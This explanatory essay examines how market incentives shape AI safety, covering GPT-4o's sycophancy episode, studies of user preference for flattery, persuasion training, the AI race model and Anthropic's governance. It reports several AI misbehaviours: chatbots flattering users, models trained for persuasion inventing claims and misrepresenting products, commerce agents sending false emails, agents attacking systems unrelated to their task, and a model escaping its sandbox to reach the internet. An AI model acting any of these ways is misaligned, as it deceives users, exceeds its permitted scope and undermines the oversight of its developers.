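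The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first public explanation, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality, saying one default could not suit 500 million people a week. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said bad behaviour could block a launch even when A/B results were good.

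OpenAI's monitoring over those two days included user feedback, so users helped expose the problem as well as cause it. A small test had measured whether people liked the new version, but it took wide use to show what the version was like in everyday use.

### Why GPT-4o came back, and why it went

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It restored the model within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got it back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update to GPT-4o, but some users evidently still found the restored version warmer than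 GPT-5.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the subscribers who had asked for the model back had needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

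That percentage understates the demand. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could select a model. About one user in eighteen subscribes, so if the 0.1% refers to all users, it amounts to nearly 2% of those who could choose. That is still a small minority, but these users had already brought a model back and influenced two later ones.

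Some of these users would not accept a replacement. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on people making their own substitutes before the retirement date. OpenAI still offered the model to software developers through its API.

### Do people prefer a sycophantic chatbot?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where online forum readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot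 that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more "in the right" than the others and were 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users reward it.

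The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, though, because the only alternative was a chatbot that told people they had behaved badly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option. They had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

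In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the economists Conlon and Schwardmann report a contrary result. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with one instructed to be more sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that last difference was weak.

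The ordinary chatbot also moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though it favoured each person's existing view. It seems to have supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Conlon and Schwardmann criticise Cheng and colleagues for comparing a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one, because that comparison cannot show whether people would have done better without AI.

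The studies can be reconciled. People seem to like some agreement, especially when upset about a friend or partner, but to dislike more of it when they are trying to get a decision right. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found that all of them were somewhat sycophantic, with no increase since 2024. That is evidence against the market steadily pushing models toward flattery. However, this test used the same economic decisions, so it could have missed a trend in personal advice.

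### Training models to win customers

Businesses that use AI to write advertisements or posts have their own audiences to please. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models learn from competing for such an audience. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. Another AI model played 20 people, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages most of the audience preferred, and in one version also on the reasons the audience gave.

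The table shows some results for the version that included the reasons. The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against the untrained model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
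| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading content became more common in most cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The rates were mostly low. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts, and although it nearly tripled in Qwen's, it still appeared in fewer than 5% of them.

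The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the simulated people's biographies with simple demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they did not have to buy anything, while a shopper who receives the wrong watch case can return it and leave a bad review.

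A later experiment used a different training method and found a larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court, with another AI model as the juror. The only substantial reward was for making the juror more confident of guilt. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with success, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. Developers have ways to limit the problem, as Wei and colleagues got better results by adding guidance on honest persuasion and penalties for dishonesty.

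Competing AI agents can also be dishonest when nobody has trained them to be. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI agents in a simulated market as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. Agents that were short of stock were more likely to send misaligned emails.

### Selling attention and selling finished work

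How a developer charges affects which of these tendencies are profitable. A company that funds its chatbot through advertising can show more advertisements with each extra conversation, so it gains when people stay longer, whether or not they needed to. OpenAI introduced advertisements on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, days before it retired GPT-4o, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). OpenAI has promised to keep advertisers from influencing the answers, but it still has an incentive to prolong conversations.

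Companies that make companion chatbots sell the conversation itself. If customers pay to feel understood, an answer that makes them feel that way is commercially good even if it leaves them worse off. A flat monthly fee changes the incentive a little, because long conversations then cost the developer money without bringing in more revenue. The developer still needs customers to feel attached enough to renew.

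Coding agents, which have driven much of the recent growth in revenue, earn money from work that customers can check by running the program. An agent that praises a bad design or falsely reports success may please its user at first, but the business using it will have to pay someone to fix the software. If that keeps happening, customers who can leave at short notice have a strong reason to do so.

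Even so, payment for work is an imperfect safeguard. Some software faults stay hidden for months. A developer that charges by use also earns money from an agent's wasted work. And a customer may be satisfied with a product that harms other people, as when a business buys sales pitches that persuade shoppers by misleading them.

### Did users want what they chose?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. This has an advantage over asking them, because people can say they want something without having to give anything up for it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, however, most people chose the sycophantic chatbot.

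But a choice is good evidence of what someone wants only if the person knows what the options are like and could realistically choose differently. There are three common reasons to doubt this with AI:

- **Habit.** Many people use whatever model appears when they open the app. Their continued use shows that it is good enough to keep, and not that they compared it with anything.
- **Ignorance.** Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They may have wanted an honest opinion and believed that they were getting one.
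- **Dependence.** People can find a product hard to give up without being better off for having it. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version felt more understood by it than those with the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

The usual reply is that overriding people's choices is paternalistic. An adult who enjoys a warm chatbot does not need a company or researcher to tell them what they really want. Some GPT-4o users had practical reasons for preferring it, and an outsider could easily mistake affection for dependence. OpenAI appealed to a similar idea when it retired the model, promising fewer preachy answers and a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults."

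This reply is strongest when people know what they are choosing. If someone deliberately selects a friendly tone, the developer should normally respect that preference. The reply is much weaker when someone asks for an honest assessment and receives flattery, because a franker answer would give them what they asked for. A developer also has to pick a default, and choosing the one with the best ratings is no more neutral than choosing the most accurate one. Offering a choice of personalities may help, though most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants would still have chosen the sycophantic chatbot.

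The charge of paternalism applies only to harms that users risk for themselves, but sycophantic replies can also affect people who didn't choose the chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read the disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic ones.

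## How the market pushes safety decisions in both directions

When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts. Every developer faces similar decisions about how long to test a model, whether to delay a release, which uses to forbid, and how much research compute to spend on safety experiments. Caution usually takes time or money. A month of extra testing gives a rival a month to release first, and chips running safety experiments can't be used to train the next model at the same time.

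Critics argue that competition for customers and investors makes AI companies careless. Anthropic in particular replies that a market can also reward care, and that a careful company has more influence over its competitors if it succeeds commercially.

### A model of the race

A well-known formal version of the critics' argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

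| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

A team's score is its capability c minus its level of caution s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team's caution affects the outcome only if that team wins.

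In an example with five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All five start out completely safe, and each values winning at 1 and losing at 0. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, so it gains 0.005 in expected value. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster, but this matters only in the one case in five where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is 0.002. Because the gain is larger than the loss, every team lowers its safety.

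As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because more wins end in disaster. The teams stop cutting at a safety level of 0.4, where the gain and the cost are both 0.002. The chance of disaster is then 60%. With only two teams, each would win half the time, so the first cut would cost 0.005, exactly what it gains, and neither team has a reason to make it. The general result for teams that know nothing about capability is

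s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With the same µ and e, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, because the runner-up could then overtake it only by dropping every precaution. A leader that is 0.8 ahead can raise its safety level to 0.8 and still win.

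More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When the importance of capability, µ, is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Reducing enmity always helps. For the five uninformed teams, halving it cuts the risk from 60% to 20%, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams or merging them.

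### Where AI companies differ from the model

The percentages come from made-up inputs and are not predictions about OpenAI or Anthropic. The forces in the model may still act on real companies, but several of its assumptions fit those companies badly.

The model has one race and one winner. In practice, AI companies release new systems every few months, and the company in second place still earns billions of dollars. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 but remained a competitor. The prize for any single release is therefore smaller than in the model. That would change if the first company to automate its own research could stay ahead permanently. A company that believes this has a reason to treat the next year as the model's single race.

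The model probably underestimates the risk because it counts only the winner's caution, and a careless company in fourth place can also release something dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. That assumption fits a catastrophe that kills people everywhere, but a chatbot that injures its users mainly hurts the company that made it, which gives that company its own reason to be careful.

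*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is. The harm would reach everyone, so a company that expects a rival to go ahead anyway does very little to protect itself by holding back.

The assumption in the race model that matters most for customers is that safety only slows a team down. The model leaves out buyers, who might prefer the safer product.

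### When customers pay for safety

Businesses say they want dependable AI. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a 2026 survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. In that survey, 55% of organisations named reliability and managing hallucinations (confident false answers) as their top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% pointed to privacy and security. Stated worries are weaker evidence of demand than purchases, but a bank that cannot trust a model's answers will probably spend less on it.

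Some of the work that makes a model dependable also makes it safer. An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product even when it poses no danger to the public, so a developer that trains agents to stay within their permissions can sell the improvement. Customers can also cancel their contracts or sue if a model fails badly.

A reputation for care can help too. The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, argues that talking about catastrophic risk has set Anthropic apart from its competitors and required little sacrifice. But the same reputation carries political risk. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

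Buyers can push a developer to be more careful only if they can tell a careful company from a careless one and are willing to switch. The developer must also expect the lost sales to outweigh whatever it gains by moving faster. Being careful is easier when rivals are careful too.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development: trust that the others will cooperate, a large benefit if everyone does (shared upside), a small loss for a company that is careful alone (low exposure), a small gain for one that cuts corners alone (low advantage), and a large loss if everyone cuts corners (shared downside).

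A made-up example with two companies shows how customers could make the difference. The numbers are the payoff to one of them:

| | The rival is careful | The rival hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| The company hurries | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. Suppose customers notice when a company hurries, and enough of them leave to reduce the payoff for hurrying alone from 4 to 2. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, the expected payoff is 3p for being careful and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for hurrying. Being careful is then the better choice whenever p is above one half.

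Customers have made care the best choice for a company that trusts its rival to be careful too. Without their influence, the company would hurry even if it had that trust. It will still hurry if it expects its rival to do so.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Buyers reward safety they notice and benefit from. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts will soon find out if the summaries are wrong. But the firm gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen. The safeguard may even annoy the firm if it occasionally blocks a harmless question.

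Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year. It prevents $4 million of expected harm to customers and $40 million to everyone else. The safeguard is worth having, but customers who care only about themselves would pay at most $4 million for it, so the developer would lose at least $6 million a year by adding it. Economists call the harm to everyone else an externality.

Courts can correct this by making the developer compensate the other victims, but only up to what the company is worth. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation at its stock-market offering, can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1.5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $5 billion to remove the danger.

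Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The company also acknowledges in the filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to the rest of the public, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about those. The complaint is fair, though part of it applies to any prospectus. A prospectus is meant to warn potential investors, so Anthropic's describes even human extinction as a risk to the business.

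Customers care about more than self-interest. Some businesses will pay more for a supplier that behaves well, because their own staff or customers would object to a worse one. But they can only do this if they can see how the supplier behaves. Outsiders find it much harder to judge whether a developer has guarded against misuse by strangers than whether its chatbot gives correct answers. In the payoff example, the payoff of 4 stays the same if customers can't see the corner-cutting.

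### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development if its safety measures fell too far behind its models. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

The company has since made a similar argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on an essay by Amodei, reports the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing.

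By Anthropic's account, competition caused the change. The race model predicts roughly this, but it doesn't support Anthropic's conclusion. If one of the five uninformed teams drops out, the other four choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. Anthropic's argument works only if it is much more careful than the companies that would lead if it dropped out. It may be, but customers and investors have to take much of that on trust.

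Other explanations are inferred from timing. Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months after the change, and investors may dislike a promise to stop work. The change also came in the same month as Anthropic's confrontation with the Pentagon, but this explanation is rather weak because the Pentagon was objecting to limits on how it could use existing models, while the promise concerned the development of new ones.

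Whatever the reason, dropping the promise does harm beyond Anthropic. A company that gives up a commitment when rivals get close makes every later commitment less believable, and trust is one of the five conditions for cooperation.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called the company "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the dropped commitments. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

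Anthropic's own business plan supports the accusation about self-improving AI, at least on Mowshowitz's reading of the plan. The number of signatures is less informative. Some signatories were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably signed for different reasons. The statement also does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, which is the comparison a customer choosing between them would need.

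### Influence through commercial success

Anthropic's founders could have tried to make AI safer without selling any. Amodei argues for selling it because a company at the front of the market can change how the others behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that Downes discusses, Amodei (2026) calls this the "race to the top": show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety.

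In a second essay two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this is supposed to work. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He adds that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with customers.

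This is plausible, and he is in a position to know, but he also has a great deal to gain from people believing it. His example is about hiring. Skilled researchers are scarce and know the companies well, and many care about what happens to the public. A typical customer has less influence and less information, so there is better evidence for a race to the top in hiring than in sales.

Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence on others when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Rivals have certainly responded to Anthropic's models by speeding up their own work. Whether the strategy does good overall depends on whether they copy its safety practices faster than they respond to its models.

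By September, Amodei had concluded that careful competition was not enough. One reason was that AI had begun to accelerate AI research. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He proposed that:

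1. Developers give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step would require other companies to join in, and Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

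Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he thinks a few companies competing for market share and investors' money shouldn't decide how fast they develop AI, particularly when the company proposing the plan is winning. Amodei's plan also gives governments a role, so Karpf's objection is strongest against the parts that a company can withdraw whenever it likes, as Anthropic had done in February.

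### The Pentagon as a customer

Customers can ask AI companies for less safety, though the more common worry is that they will not pay for enough of it. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it would not allow their use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human making the decision.

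In February, President Trump said that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk threatens its sales to businesses as well as to the government, since any company that supplies the Pentagon now has a reason to avoid Anthropic. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that, however the case ends, customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

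In August, a federal district court largely agreed with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. But in September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon soon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and some ChatGPT users left in protest. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The two companies' positions were therefore closer than the sequence of events suggests, though the effect of such limits depends on how the contract words them and who decides whether the customer has broken them.

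Anthropic refused a large customer's terms, and the government then punished the company. The customer had another supplier almost immediately, which fits the race model. Under that model, when several companies can do the work, one that refuses may lose the business while the customer gets much the same service elsewhere.

OpenAI's reasons for signing are less clear. It may have wanted the revenue, thought it could negotiate acceptable limits, or both. Anthropic's refusal may also have helped keep some limits in OpenAI's contract by making them a public issue, a benefit that Anthropic's own sales figures would not reflect.

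It is similarly hard to judge whether the refusal helped Anthropic win other customers. Its revenue grew very quickly in the following months, so the dispute did not ruin it. But businesses were buying coding agents in huge numbers at the time, and they would probably have done so even without the dispute.

### When developers slowed down

Despite the competition, both companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in September after one of its models broke out of its sandbox (a closed test environment) and reached the internet. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed an internal alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, disclosed this in a Politico interview summarised in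 Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026).

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect it better against theft. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop later ones. So Anthropic was willing to slow down somewhat on its own, contrary to what Mowshowitz had expected in October. But Landymore notes that Amodei had earlier called for a wait of 60 days.

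These delays count against a strict reading of the race model, in which competition always overrides safety. They don't prove that customers reward caution, however, because several motives could produce the same delay. Buyers do pay for some kinds of safety, and a model that escapes its test environment would be hard to sell to a bank. The executives may also be afraid of what they are building, or hope to discourage stricter regulation.

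In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's speed. He also supported Amodei's call for pacing and accepted that the shift would have downsides, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). A company gives up much less by making such statements than by cancelling a release, but they help a little with trust, since each company's willingness to wait depends on what it expects from the others.

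*Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that an interviewer at a conference on 18 November asked Altman whether Anthropic was developing AI safely. "I don't know," he said, adding that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. Shares in Anthropic, his main competitor, began trading the next day, so his doubts were commercially convenient. But he also asked for more caution and called "the race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing, a criticism that applied to OpenAI as well.

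Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safer when companies don't know how capable their rivals are, and a company that learns a competitor is close behind does have a reason to hurry. This need not contradict Altman's complaint about the fog, because a company that can check how careful its competitors are no longer has to assume the worst. Outside evaluators could help by reporting on safety practices while keeping technical progress confidential. Customers could use the same reports, since they now have little way of knowing which developers protect people other than their customers.

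## Whether company structure can protect safety decisions from shareholders

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced at the end of November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model. Shareholders who dislike such a decision have several ways to press for a different one. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual legal structures meant to limit that pressure.

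### How shareholders press a company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who can hire and dismiss the chief executive. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its own governance, points out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares. The general public has no comparable influence over directors, even when a company's products put people at risk.

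Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over everyday business decisions, because courts leave those to the directors, but directors have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation.

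The share price can influence a company without a vote or lawsuit. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), expects the price to react if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits, which would give investors a reason to press the company. A lower price also means a company must sell more shares to raise the same amount of money.

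Funders can also write conditions into their contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Under such terms, a company that delays a profitable model could miss a target and lose access to funding when its income is already lower than planned.

Employees are also shareholders. NPR reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns a stake worth more than $20 billion and that the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion. Even if that total includes the founders, the rest average around $15 million each. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. A researcher who argues for a delay may lose money if it happens, but one who is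 already rich can afford to resign in protest.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires directors of public benefit corporations to weigh shareholders' interests, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The law doesn't set how much weight each gets, so directors may either delay or release a model that would make money.

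Under the Delaware statute, directors satisfy this balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who thinks a model is dangerous can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

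The law therefore does more to protect directors who act cautiously than to restrain those who don't. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, when it said that its legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit is costly. She wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their models' safeguards if they face more competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything. She also doubts that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" would ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. The public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller, so they offer little precedent.

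### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make most of its directors answer to someone other than investors. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and elect four of its seven directors. In its October prospectus, Anthropic sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
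| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The founders' joint company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Election of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus kept both the founders' majority and the trust's four seats. Even if every Class A holder backed a resolution demanding faster releases, the founders could use their special share to defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic tells public investors that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

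Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together the founders own roughly 9% of Anthropic, so the special share gives them far more votes than their investment would. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share expires once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

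The extra votes for Anthropic's founders were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Investors often accept such terms. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from finance professor Jay Ritter.

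Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have no general vote either. If they sell their shares to unaffiliated buyers, those shares generally become Class A and gain votes, but only within the 49.9%.

### How independent the trust is

The trust has only partial control over one of the four seats that make up its majority on the seven-member board. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three, and that the founders hold most of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Gadinis concludes that the trust may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

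The trustees also cannot manage Anthropic or set its strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can ask for information under arrangements described by the lawyers who designed the trust for the company (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Anthropic can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

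The trustees' expertise has also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems safe. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees with broad experience may be good at standing up to executives, but they would probably need help to judge a disputed safety test.

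Outside shareholders will rarely be able to enforce the trust's terms. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, they need at least 10% of the voting shares to sue, not counting the founders' special share or any shares the trustees own. They must have held their shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the offering price, a stake that size is worth roughly $100 billion, compared with the $2 million of shares needed to sue over the public benefit duty. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the terms without meeting the 10% threshold.

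### How the founders could remove the trust

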